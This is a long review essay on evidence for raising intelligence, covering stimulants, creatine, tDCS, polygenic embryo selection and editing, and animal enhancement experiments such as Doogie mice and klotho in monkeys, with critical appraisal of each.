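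Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 took part in four sessions at least a week apart. They took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of d-amphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil and a placebo, one per session in random order, all in identical capsules. The drug doses were at the high end of what doctors prescribe. Ninety minutes after each dose, the participants attempted eight knapsack problems twice each.

People worked harder on the drugs. They spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem with methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer with amphetamine, and moved six or seven more items in or out of the bag. Modafinil had smaller effects in the same direction, but these could have been due to chance. With methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo.

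Despite the extra work, the drugs did not significantly change how often people found the best combination, which was about half the time. The average value of what they packed fell slightly. All three drugs reduced the value they gained per move by about as much as making the problems one and a half levels harder on a scale from 0 to 4.

Bowman and colleagues define quality of effort as value per move, but this falls whenever someone makes more moves to reach the same result. The first full bag people put together is better evidence that they were thinking less well. On the drugs, it shared fewer items with the best solution, which suggests that they were choosing more at random.

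The drugs seemed to reverse people's relative performance. Those who gained more value per move than average with the placebo tended to gain less than average with each drug, and vice versa. The correlations between performance with the placebo and with the drug were −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for amphetamine. Regression to the mean would bring the two groups closer together but would not normally reverse their order.

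I would expect two drugs as similar as methylphenidate and amphetamine to help the same people, and they didn't.

People who did relatively well with one tended to do relatively badly with the other, while amphetamine and modafinil had closely matching effects (a correlation of 0.70). The reversal is hard to explain and, with only 40 participants, needs confirming in a larger experiment.

Working harder can still help in research, where many problems take years of dull work. But, like Chiang's programmer in the locked room, someone who puts in more hours may never have the idea she needs.

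### The inverted U

Stimulants help some people and not others, and a common explanation is that the brain works best with a moderate amount of dopamine. On this account, performance rises with dopamine up to a point and then falls, forming an upside-down U.

Suppose performance is 100 − d², where d is the distance from the best level of dopamine, and a drug raises dopamine by 2 units. Someone who starts 4 units too low goes from 84 to 96. Someone who starts 1 unit too low ends up 1 unit too high and stays at 99. Someone already at the best level drops from 100 to 96. In this model, the drug most helps people whose dopamine is furthest below the best level, and a second dose can undo the benefit of the first, which would make the drug a poor basis for repeated improvement.

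There is some evidence that stimulants help people with weaker working memory more. *Prescription stimulants in individuals with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* describes an experiment in which people with lower working memory scores on a placebo improved more with methylphenidate. However, regression to the mean could account for at least part of this difference. Testing ability separately beforehand avoids this problem. Sambeth and colleagues gave most of their students such a test, in which they repeated strings of digits, but the results did not explain who did well in the exam or change the finding about the drug.

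The evidence about dopamine is also thin. Two brain-scan studies found that people who make more dopamine have better working memory, but *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates* notes that both were small. There may also be no single best level of dopamine. *Antipsychotic medications and cognitive functioning in bipolar disorder* summarises a theory in which dopamine in the prefrontal cortex helps people focus on one thing, while dopamine in a deeper region, the striatum, helps them switch to another. A dose that helps someone concentrate on a proof might then make it harder to abandon an approach that isn't working.

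### Creatine and the racetams

Creatine, a supplement popular with athletes, helps cells replace energy quickly, and brain cells use a lot of energy. *Creatine supplementation and exercise in aging*, a 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis of 16 trials with 492 adults. In those trials, creatine improved memory by 0.31 standard deviations (nearly 5 IQ points on the generous conversion) and increased mental speed, but had no significant effect on overall cognitive function. The reviewers rated the evidence moderate for memory and low for everything else.

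Some of the studies are very weak. *Reprogramming brain bioenergetics in depression* describes one in which 12 men took creatine for 20 days while doing an exercise programme. Their average score on a cognitive test rose from 32 to 47, but this was compared only with their own earlier scores, so the exercise or taking the test again could have produced the improvement.

Like caffeine, creatine may be most useful to tired people. Gordji-Nejad, Matusch and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Dose Creatine Reduces Sleep Deprivation-Induced Deterioration in Cognitive Performance*, gave 29 healthy people a single dose of creatine or a placebo while keeping them awake for 21 hours. Creatine reduced the decline in their cognitive performance, which is different from raising it above their usual level.

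There is even less evidence on the racetams, a family of drugs, including piracetam, that people often take hoping to improve their memory. Roberts and colleagues wanted to include racetams but left them out because they found only one suitable study in healthy adults. We don't have good evidence on whether racetams make healthy people more intelligent.

### Electrical stimulation

Transcranial direct-current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak electric current between electrodes on a person's head. The current is too weak to make neurons fire by itself, but it can make them slightly more likely to fire when other signals arrive. People can buy a device or build one at home.

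Some early results were promising, but even these came with drawbacks. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment in which stimulating one part of the brain helped people learn to work with numbers but made it harder for them to automatically use what they had learned. Stimulating another part had the opposite effect.

Researchers still can't say whether transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) reliably improves working memory in healthy people. *The Instantaneous Effect and Its Mechanism of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (Lu and Yu, 2025) describes its effect as unclear. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of adding tDCS to memory training as unclear too.

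Encouraging results have not led to a dependable method, probably for several reasons. Much of the current runs through the scalp without reaching the brain, and the rest spreads well beyond the intended area. The amount that reaches the brain depends on the thickness of a person's skull and the folds of their brain, so the same setting can affect two people differently. The current also makes the skin tingle, so participants may realize they are getting the real treatment. Researchers can choose among many electrode positions, currents and tests, and if they try enough combinations on small groups, some will appear to work by chance.

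### Why evolution might have left something to improve

Many of these disappointments would make sense if evolution had already made the easy improvements. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Bostrom and Sandberg suggest asking of any proposed enhancement why we have not already evolved it, a question they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. If a little more dopamine made everyone cleverer without drawbacks, a few mutations could have provided it long ago. The fact that they didn't suggests that the extra dopamine has drawbacks or doesn't help much.

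Bostrom and Sandberg do not conclude that enhancement is hopeless. They allow three kinds of exception.

We might be able to improve on the brain evolution gave us because circumstances have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and our ancestors were often short of food. A baby's head also had to fit through the birth canal. Now that we have plentiful food and caesarean sections, a brain that is larger or uses more energy might be worth having. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, apply the same reasoning to stimulants. A hunter on the savannah had to notice approaching predators, while an office worker has to look at a spreadsheet for hours, so a drug that increases concentration but reduces awareness of the surroundings could be useful today. They are more cautious about using caffeine or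 modafinil to sleep less, because sleep has functions besides saving energy that we don't fully understand.

Another exception is that people may want something that doesn't help them leave more descendants. Contraception is an obvious example.

Finally, evolution can't make everything. It probably couldn't produce silicon chips any more than it could produce Yudkowsky's steel bones. It is also slow. A mutation that increases reproductive success by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population, or about 230,000 years in humans.

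The challenge is useful for choosing between ideas, but it can't replace a trial. Stimulants seem to pass it because modern work rewards concentration, but Bowman's participants still did slightly worse on a packing task while on stimulants. People can also easily think of a changed circumstance or a hidden drawback to explain a result they have already seen.

Brain implants are a particularly good answer to the challenge, because evolution could never have made one. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that such devices may not work well with the brain or the rest of the body. Surgeons have implanted electrodes in people with Parkinson's disease, epilepsy and paralysis, for whom the possible benefits can justify an operation on the brain. The risk of bleeding or infection is much harder to justify in a healthy volunteer. We can learn little from these patients about whether an implant could raise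 normal intelligence, because an implant that helps a paralysed man move a cursor restores something he has lost. For a healthy person, an implant that only provided a connection to a computer would have to be considerably better than a phone to justify the operation.

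## Genetic prediction and the selection of embryos

Fertility treatment may give a couple several embryos when they want only one child. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and estimate which would grow into the most intelligent adult. This doesn't require knowing what the DNA does in the brain, so embryo selection is the strongest candidate for raising normal intelligence without understanding how brains work. Companies already sell the test. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, from December 2026, describes Nucleus Genomics, an American company that offers predictions of height, eye colour and intelligence.

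### From DNA to a score

Researchers find the relevant DNA with an association study. They collect DNA and test scores from hundreds of thousands of people and look at the places where people's DNA commonly differs. At each place, a person has zero, one or two copies of a particular variant. If the average IQ is 100 among people with no copies, 100.15 among those with one and 100.3 among those with two, the estimated effect is 0.15 points per copy.

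Single genetic variants have very small effects on intelligence. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis on Gwern.net, uses 0.2 IQ points as a typical figure. Researchers test around a million variants at once, so they need very strong evidence to rule out flukes. Even with 600,000 people, they would have only about an even chance of confirming a common variant that changes IQ by 0.15 points.

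A polygenic score multiplies the estimated effect of each genetic variant by the number of copies a person has, then adds up the results across the genome. Someone with two copies of a variant worth 0.15 points and one copy of a variant worth −0.1 gets 0.2 points from the two. Many of the estimates will be wrong, but the errors partly cancel out, so the total can still be informative without confirming each variant.

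*What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) points out that almost all the variants in these scores are in stretches of DNA with no known function. Many of them probably do nothing. But people inherit DNA in long blocks, so a variant that does nothing can still predict intelligence if it is usually inherited with a nearby variant that affects the brain. For choosing between embryos, it is nearly as useful as the variant that has the effect.

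### Why siblings are the best test

An association study can't show why people with a variant score higher. The variant may improve the brain. But it may also be common in a region with good schools, or it may have led the parents to keep more books at home, which would help even children who didn't inherit it. A polygenic score may therefore predict people's intelligence partly by predicting their family background.

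For a couple choosing between their own embryos, only the direct effect of the DNA on the child matters, because the embryos all have the same parents and would grow up in the same home. Researchers can measure this effect by comparing siblings, whose genetic differences are a matter of chance.

Genetic scores can predict much less well among siblings than among unrelated people. Emily Merchant, quoted in a UC Davis magazine article, says the latest score for years of education accounts for about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. The correlation is the square root of the share of variance explained, so it falls from 0.39 to 0.22. A company that relied on the figure for unrelated people would overstate the benefit to parents by about 70%.

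### What choosing the best embryo is worth

About half of the genetic variance in a population is found among children of the same parents. If polygenic scores are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 in the population, the scores of one couple's embryos therefore have a variance of about ½ and a standard deviation of about √½, or 0.71.

The highest-scoring of a couple's n embryos will on average be k of these standard deviations above the couple's mean, where k is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten embryos, k is 1.54, so the best embryo's expected score is 1.54 × 0.71 = 1.09 above the mean.

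Finally, let b be the direct effect of the score, meaning how many standard deviations intelligence rises when the score rises by one. A standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so the expected gain over choosing an embryo at random is:

**gain in IQ points = 15 × k × b × √½**

The value of b is in dispute. Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist and critic of embryo selection, in effect uses 0.37 as the maximum for any score based on common variants in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, published in The Infinitesimal. With ten embryos, that gives 15 × 1.54 × 0.37 × 0.71, or about 6 points. Herasight, an American company that sells embryo tests, estimates about 0.45 for its own score, which gives about 7 points.

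Shulman and Bostrom (2014) used a higher upper limit in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They assumed that common variants account for half the variance in intelligence and that the score includes every variant's effect without error, which makes b equal to 0.71.

Expected gain in IQ points:

| Embryos | k | b = 0.37 | b = 0.45 | b = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
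| 5 | 1.16 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 24.3 |

Adding more embryos soon makes little difference. To double the gain from ten embryos, a couple would need between 500 and 1,000. In Gusev's simulation of selection for education, ten embryos added the equivalent of about ten months of schooling, and it took 1,000 to add another ten months. A better score helps more, because the gain is proportional to b for any number of embryos.

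Some critics, including Porneso, think the scores predict too poorly for ranking embryos to bring much benefit. Porneso says they explain about 10% of the variance in a trait on average. But parents only need to know which embryo is likely to have the highest IQ, not what that IQ will be. If a score also explained 10% of the variance among siblings, b would be the square root of 0.1, or 0.32, and choosing from ten embryos would still add about 5 points.

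Some advertised figures are larger. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, Nucleus projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If this is the gap between the best and the worst, the gain over a random embryo is half as large, about 7 points, which agrees with the formula. Gusev objects to comparing the best embryo with the worst because no couple would otherwise choose the worst on purpose.

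The gain is also only an average. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5 and b is 0.45, the best-scoring of ten embryos would grow up to be more intelligent than a randomly chosen sibling about 69% of the time. Gusev adds that a person's scores on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average. Parents might therefore never notice a gain of 6 points in their own child, but the effect would be noticeable across a country. If everyone gained 6 points, the share of people scoring above today's 130 would rise from 2.3% to 5.5%.

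Very intelligent parents also face regression to the mean. If two parents both score 130 and 60% of the variance in IQ is heritable, their children will average about 118, and choosing the best of ten embryos would raise this to about 125. If 80% is heritable, choosing the best of ten would give about 131. For such parents, selection may do little more than produce a child as intelligent as they are.

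### Herasight's study

Herasight's estimate comes from a study its researchers published in April 2026. They built their score largely from data on British volunteers in UK Biobank, many of whom had taken a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. They held out 4,642 pairs of siblings to check the score. When people were compared without regard to family, those whose score was one standard deviation higher did 0.41 standard deviations better on the test. Between siblings, the figure was 0.36. The association is therefore only about an eighth weaker within families (a ratio of 0.88), a far smaller drop than for the education score.

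The researchers also studied 736 pairs of American siblings aged nine or ten, who had taken ten different tests. The direct effect was again 0.36. The ratio was 0.96, but with so few pairs the true ratio could easily be much lower.

All the authors work for Herasight and own shares in it. They also kept their method of building the score secret, so nobody else can reproduce it, and one of the journal's three reviewers wanted to reject the paper unless they revealed it. But they built the score without data from the siblings, so the siblings are a fair test of it. They also report similar conclusions for a second score, which they built from published results by a standard method. The secrecy therefore casts more doubt on the strength Herasight claims for its score than on whether such scores work within families.

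The score also predicted differences in siblings' lives. A sibling whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.15 standard deviations more education, a job with 0.16 standard deviations more status and a family income 0.10 standard deviations higher, but was no happier. The best of ten embryos has a score only 1.09 standard deviations above average, so these figures are close to what selection would achieve. They suggest a modest advantage at work, but we can't tell from them whether the chosen children would make better scientists.

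### Correcting for an unreliable test

The sibling comparisons gave direct effects of about 0.36, and correcting for errors in the tests raised this to 0.45. UK Biobank's test has 13 questions and takes only a few minutes. When people took it twice, their two results had a correlation of just 0.61, so chance has a large effect on the results. Since DNA can't predict this chance variation, an unreliable test makes a polygenic score look less accurate than it is.

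The standard correction is to divide by the square root of the test's reliability. For the British siblings, this gives 0.355 ÷ √0.607 = 0.456. The American children's tests had a reliability of 0.80, so the same correction raises their figure only to 0.41. The average, giving more weight to the larger sample, is 0.45. With ten embryos, the correction increases the expected gain from 5.8 to 7.3 points.

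This seems reasonable, since parents who pay for the test want a more intelligent child, not a better score on one short quiz. But it assumes that whatever the quiz measures reliably is general intelligence, when some of it may be a talent for words and numbers. Herasight's researchers tried to address this by estimating general intelligence from several tests, and got about 0.44 in both countries.

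The correction also accounts for most of the disagreement with Gusev, whose estimated maximum of 0.37 is uncorrected. Before correction, Herasight's score falls just below that maximum. If the tests behind his figure were as unreliable as UK Biobank's, correcting for this would raise his maximum to 0.48, and the gain from choosing among ten embryos from 6 points to almost 8.

### Gusev's objections

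Gusev thinks even the best possible score would be disappointing. His 0.37 is the square root of 0.14, the share of the variance in IQ that common variants could explain within families, according to a large study of siblings. Larger association studies would bring scores closer to this limit but not past it. For height, a comment on The Infinitesimal puts the share at 0.4 to 0.5.

However, the limit applies only to common variants. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* cites a study in which common variants accounted for 23% of the variance in intelligence and rarer variants, which relatives tend to share, accounted for another 31%. Sequencing whole genomes could eventually add the rarer variants to the score, but progress will be slow because few people carry any one of them.

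A child inherits only half of each parent's DNA, but the other half can still predict the child's intelligence, perhaps because it influenced the home the parents provided. He also points out that in UK Biobank, genetic variants' effects through parents had a correlation of −0.59 with their direct effects on the child's intelligence. This is strange, because we might expect the variants that make children more intelligent to make parents better at raising intelligent children too. Research volunteers are unusual, which can distort such results, but a simulation with strong distortion of this kind produced a correlation of only −0.26.

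Gusev suspects that the studies contain unidentified errors, rather than concluding that the same variants help children and make parents worse. These errors could also affect polygenic scores and might have consequences over several generations. This is a good reason to distrust scores that companies have tested only on unrelated people. It is less of a problem for comparisons between siblings, because their parents' genes affect them both.

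Side effects may be a more serious objection. Many variants affect more than one trait, so choosing an embryo for intelligence also changes other traits. Gusev cites genetic correlations with IQ of 0.21 for autism and −0.25 for conscientiousness. In his simulation, choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score for education out of ten made the child about 1.4 times as likely to have bipolar disorder, which would raise a 1% risk to 1.4%.

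In *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander, who discloses a conflict of interest, replies that parents whose daughter gets into Harvard are not upset that her intelligence slightly raises her risk of anorexia. He says they should feel the same if they chose an embryo for its intelligence. This is persuasive for small risks of rare illnesses, but lower conscientiousness could matter more, particularly to anyone hoping the children will do difficult research.

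To look for side effects of selecting for intelligence, Herasight's researchers studied over 5,600 American children. Those with higher genetic scores for intelligence had fewer symptoms of ADHD and fewer psychotic-like experiences, and were no more likely to have autistic traits. But the study compared children from different families, so better homes could explain some of the benefit. Couples can also reduce the risk of side effects by considering several genetic scores, though this makes the gain in intelligence smaller.

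### What couples would get in practice

Ten healthy embryos is optimistic. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the typical number at about five, and some of those will be lost to freezing, failed implantation or miscarriage. If the best of ten embryos fails, the couple has to use the second best, and the expected gain at b = 0.45 drops from 7.3 points to 4.8.

The same analysis modelled these losses for two groups of real patients. It used the best score available in 2016, which would have added about 3 points when choosing among ten healthy embryos. After the losses, the average gain was 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. A score as good as Herasight's would raise these gains to roughly 1 and 1.7 points. Young couples without fertility problems should gain more, as should couples willing to go through treatment several times.

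The score is also less accurate for people with little European ancestry, because most volunteers in association studies are of European descent. A marker that usually accompanies a useful variant in one population may not do so in another. Herasight's score had 89% as large an effect in Hispanic Americans as in European Americans, 66% in African Americans and 59% in East Asian Americans, though the last group had only 136 children. For an African American couple with ten embryos, the gain would be about 4.8 points instead of 7.3.

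Nobody has tested the intelligence of an adult whose parents chose them as an embryo for that trait. The first baby chosen with a polygenic score was born in 2020, but the company that provided the score offered predictions only about health. Companies began to advertise predictions of intelligence in 2025, so informative tests of children chosen this way are still years away.

In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said the evidence did not yet support using polygenic scores to choose embryos. Live Science (2026) notes that scientists have not agreed on how accurate the scores would need to be.

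Adult siblings are nevertheless a good substitute for a trial, because each of them grew from one of the embryos their parents could have had. The main weakness is that they grew up decades ago. Porneso gives the extreme example of a score for education based on sixteenth-century women, which would predict nothing today. Conditions have changed much less since UK Biobank's volunteers were at school, and the score worked about as well in American children born much later. Selection very likely has some effect on intelligence.

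### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Choosing among a couple's embryos can only produce a child they might have had by luck. Shulman and Bostrom thought this would have a significant but probably not drastic effect over fifty years. They expected much larger changes from repeating the selection before anyone is born. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits the modern form of the idea to Shulman in 2009. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes the steps from the later paper, which are roughly these:

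1. Read the DNA of a batch of embryos and choose those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, within six months.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are as large as desired.

If laboratories kept the best of every ten embryos and b stayed at 0.45, each round would add about 7 points. Ten rounds would take five years and raise the average child's score from 100 to 173.

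A simple model shows why there would still be room to improve after ten rounds. Suppose that 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence, that each has two equally common variants, and that every copy of the better variant adds 0.15 points. A person could then have up to 20,000 copies of the better variants, two at each place, and the average person would have 10,000. A gain of 73 points would require fewer than 500 of the remaining 10,000.

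The gains would probably shrink for other reasons. Each round reshuffles the DNA, which separates markers from the variants they stand for, and b falls. Normally researchers could correct this with a new association study, but embryos can't take intelligence tests, so the laboratory would be selecting for a high score without checking that the score still predicted intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom also warn about inbreeding. To avoid it, a laboratory would need many donors, which would leave the children less closely related to the couples raising them.

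Laboratories can read an embryo's DNA and grow stem cells from it, but they can't yet do the second step, which is to reliably turn human stem cells into working sperm and eggs. EA Forum calls this the main technical obstacle, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* says most progress has been in mice and rats. Without this step, nobody can complete even one round. The step would also let couples make hundreds of embryos at once, though according to the formula, selecting from even 100 embryos would add only about 12 points.

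Even if repeated selection worked, it would not be strictly recursive. The embryos in one round do not improve the method used in the next, so any recursive effect could come only after the children grew up.

### Editing embryos

Scientists could also try to change an embryo's DNA directly. In *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, Tangermann (2026) reported in June that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, when an edit can pass into every cell of the body. They used base editing, which changes individual letters of DNA. *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes this method as often better than earlier ones. In 2025, doctors used it to treat a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder.

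That disorder had a known genetic cause, whereas intelligence depends on thousands of variants. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that scientists could safely make perhaps five different edits in an embryo, that each correct edit would add about 0.2 IQ points, and that as few as one in ten of the variants in a polygenic score might be causal. The others are only markers, which are useful for selecting embryos, but editing them has no effect. At that rate, the expected gain from five edits is 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1 IQ points.

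Even if scientists knew which variants were causal, five edits would add only 1 point, and Chiang's 30 points would take about 150 correct edits. A variant that added several points would make this much easier, but researchers have found none, and they would probably have found a common one by now. The estimate of five safe edits may be out of date. In 2019 a team made about 2,600 edits in one cell, but it is unclear whether the technique could make many different changes at chosen places. Nobody yet knows which edits to make or can safely make hundreds of different ones in a human embryo.

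A laboratory that could build a whole human genome from chemicals could make all the changes at once, but this technology doesn't exist either. A person given the better variant at every place in the simple model above would have 10,000 more copies of the better variants than average. At 0.15 points each, that adds 1,500 points, or a hundred standard deviations, the same figure that Hsu reached for the limit of genetic engineering. The calculation assumes that each copy adds 0.15 points no matter how many others the person has. In this model, nearly everyone alive is within about 200 copies of the average, so association studies can't show what another 10,000 would do.

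## Attempts to raise the intelligence of animals

Chiang says nobody has raised even an animal's intelligence. This is easier to test than his claim about people, because scientists can breed rats for many generations, add genes to a mouse or put human cells in its brain. They have often reported success, but usually the animals did better on only a few tests of learning or memory, and a rat can do well in a maze for reasons other than intelligence.

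### Rats bred for a maze

In California in the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon began the best-known breeding experiment. He counted the wrong turns rats made in a maze with 17 junctions. He then mated the rats that made the fewest errors with one another, and did the same with those that made the most. By about the seventh generation, the "bright" and "dull" lines barely overlapped, and further breeding did little to widen the gap.

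*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, an analysis of later experiments, points out that a rat could solve Tryon's maze by memorising a series of left and right turns, or by following the scent of earlier rats to the exit. The psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues later tested Tryon's rats in a different maze, where they could take a shortcut to the food. About as many dull rats as bright ones took it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because other researchers have mostly failed to get rats to take the shortcut in Tolman's maze, and a problem that hardly any rat can solve won't show which rats are cleverer.

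In experiments published in 1949, L. V. Searle gave both lines a wide range of tests and found that the bright rats were not better at everything. They were more motivated by food, which was the reward in Tryon's maze, but less motivated to escape from water. The dull rats seemed nervous of the mechanical parts of the apparatus. Tryon had therefore bred partly for appetite and calmness. He had also bred the dull line to perform worse, so the gap between the lines overstates how far the bright rats had improved on ordinary ones.

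*A larger brain confers a benefit* reports an experiment in which researchers bred guppies for either large or small brains. By the third generation, the large-brained males had brains 13.8% heavier than those of the small-brained males. They also improved faster over two weeks of practice in a maze with a female at the end. The researchers hadn't selected the fish for maze performance, so the larger brains probably helped them learn. But the experiment compared the two lines only with each other, so we can't tell whether the large-brained line had become better at learning or the small-brained line had become worse.

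### Do animals have general intelligence?

Some animals seem to have a general factor like g in people. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of one in mice, dogs and non-human primates, and in some studies of birds. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) found evidence of one in pigeons, in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. According to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, the factor accounts for 30% to 60% of the differences in performance in animals, a range that includes the figure for humans.

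The cause may not be the same, however. The size of the factor depends on which tasks the researchers choose, and if many of the tasks require an animal to connect a cue with a reward, the factor may only measure how fast the animal forms such connections. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs but calls it "only a statistical construct" for now. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* also explains that a general factor describes how the members of a population differ and doesn't measure how broad any one animal's abilities are. A species could have a strong general factor and still solve very few kinds of problem.

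In animals, as in people, a gain on one task is not enough to show that a treatment has raised intelligence. *Rodent strain differences in sensory function and gating* describes an experiment in which pigmented rats were generally better than albino rats at learning that a signal predicts food, but slightly worse at finding their way through water. Researchers would also need to rule out changes in behaviour unrelated to thinking. *Does Invasion Success Reflect Superior Cognitive Ability?* reports that one species of lizard reached the food in a maze sooner than another, but the difference disappeared when the researchers subtracted the time the lizards spent sitting still.

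### Mice with extra NR2B

The most famous animals with enhanced intelligence are the "Doogie" mice, named after a teenage doctor in an American television series. The neurobiologist Joe Tsien and his colleagues made them by altering the NMDA receptor, a protein that responds when two connected neurons are active at the same time. Its response helps strengthen the connection between them, which is probably how the brain stores many memories. One component of the receptor, NR2B, lets through more current than the component that partly replaces it as a mouse grows up. Tsien's team made the mice produce extra NR2B in the forebrain, so that the adults' receptors were more like those of young mice.

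*Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice* (1999) compares the genetically altered mice with normal ones on several tests. In one, a mouse explored two objects, and the researchers later replaced one of them. A mouse that remembers the old object will spend more time on the new one. The altered and normal mice did equally well after an hour. The altered mice did much better after one day and after three days, but their advantage had gone after a week. They also learned faster where a platform was hidden in a pool of water, and were quicker to fear a place where they had received a shock and to lose that fear once the shocks stopped. Scientific American's *Making Smart Mice* called the animals "brainier", though all these tests were of learning and memory.

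A later study, *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2009), reported that extra NR2B also improved memory in rats. *Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex Long-Term Potentiation* (Cui, Jin and colleagues, 2011) found better working memory in mice, and *Genetic Overexpression of NR2B Subunit Enhances Social Recognition Memory* (Jacobs and Tsien, 2012) found that altered animals were better at remembering others they had met. But Tsien is an author of all three papers, so they are not independent replications. The similar effects of other genetic changes are more reassuring. *Enhancement of physiology via adaptive transcription* describes three that strengthened the signals between neurons and improved memory in mice.

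*A saturation hypothesis to explain both enhanced and impaired learning* notes that making connections between neurons easier to change has improved learning in some experiments and impaired it in others. One possible reason for the impairment is that everyday activity changes these connections so much that they have little room to change further when training begins.

Extra NR2B also seems to make pain last longer. In 2001 Feng Wei, Min Zhuo and colleagues found that the altered mice reacted normally to brief pain, but more strongly and for longer to an injury that caused inflammation. This may be one reason NR2B normally declines in adulthood, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

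### Mice with human brain cells

Extra NR2B only gives a mouse more of something it already makes. In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues at the University of Rochester went further and gave mice human glial progenitors, brain cells that develop into the cells that support neurons. Astrocytes, one type of support cell, are much larger and more complex in humans than in mice, and *Future think* says their internal signals are about three times as fast.

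The researchers put the cells into the brains of newborn mice with weakened immune systems. *Human astrocytes* describes how the cells spread through the cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and grew into astrocytes that still looked and behaved like human ones. They also touched more of the connections between neurons than mouse astrocytes do, according to *Modeling and Targeting Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models*. The mice learned faster than normal ones in several tests, including a maze and a test of noticing that an object had moved. Mice that received glial cells from other mice did not learn faster, so the operation alone doesn't explain the result.

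A later experiment with human glial cells is too different to count as a replication. In *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice*, the transplanted cells mostly became a different type of glial cell. The improvement in learning was associated with a mutation that causes Alzheimer's disease in people, which is unexpected for a method of raising intelligence. The paper recommends caution in interpreting such transplants.

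### Klotho in mice and monkeys

Klotho is a hormone that declines with age, and extra klotho makes mice live longer. In *Life extension factor klotho enhances cognition* (2014), mice that made more of the hormone did better on several tests of learning and memory. Dena Dubal, one of the researchers, says in Technology Networks' *Anti aging factor offers brain boost too* that these mice did twice as well as normal mice on some tests, such as remembering where a platform was hidden in a pool. On others, they did only slightly better. Young mice benefited too, so klotho was not just repairing the effects of age.

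The benefit disappeared when the researchers blocked NR2B. If klotho and the Doogie mice's extra gene work through the same receptor, a mouse with both might do little better than a mouse with one.

Klotho has a better record of replication than the other treatments. *The Importance of α-Klotho in Depression and Cognitive Impairment* describes an experiment in which five days of injections with a klotho fragment improved spatial learning and working memory in both young and old mice. *Exploiting the neuroprotective effects of α-klotho* reports that normal mice had better learning and memory six months after a virus carried the klotho gene into their brains. Raising klotho only in the hippocampus also helped mice on three learning tasks, but these mice built fewer or poorer nests, which *Enhanced Expression of Secreted α-Klotho in the Hippocampus Alters Nesting Behavior* interprets as a possible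 harm to social behaviour.

Castner, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Longevity factor klotho enhances cognition in aged nonhuman primates*, tested klotho on rhesus monkeys aged 15 to 28, or very roughly 45 to 84 in human years. Each monkey watched someone hide food in one of several wells, waited behind a screen, and then chose a well. Before treatment, they chose correctly about 70% of the time. Four hours after an injection of 10 micrograms per kilogram, nine monkeys did better than untreated monkeys, and the benefit lasted at least two weeks. Doses two and three times as large made no significant difference.

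The monkeys were old, so klotho may only have restored memory they had lost. They also took just one kind of test, and the researchers didn't assign them to treatments at random. Some of the authors worked for Unity Biotechnology, which held a licence to develop klotho. Another company, Jocasta Neuroscience, has since taken over the licence and plans the first human trial of its klotho treatment for 2027, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Jocasta expands UCSF α-klotho licence ahead of 2027 Phase I trial*. The trial is part of an effort to treat cognitive impairment, not to enhance healthy people.

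### Monkeys with human genes

If human genes make human brains unusual, putting them into monkeys might make monkeys more intelligent. The clearest effect so far is on brain growth. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues gave marmosets ARHGAP11B, a gene that only humans have. Marmosets normally have nearly smooth brains, but the fetuses with this gene developed a larger, folded cortex. The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth, partly for ethical reasons, so nobody knows what such marmosets could have learned.

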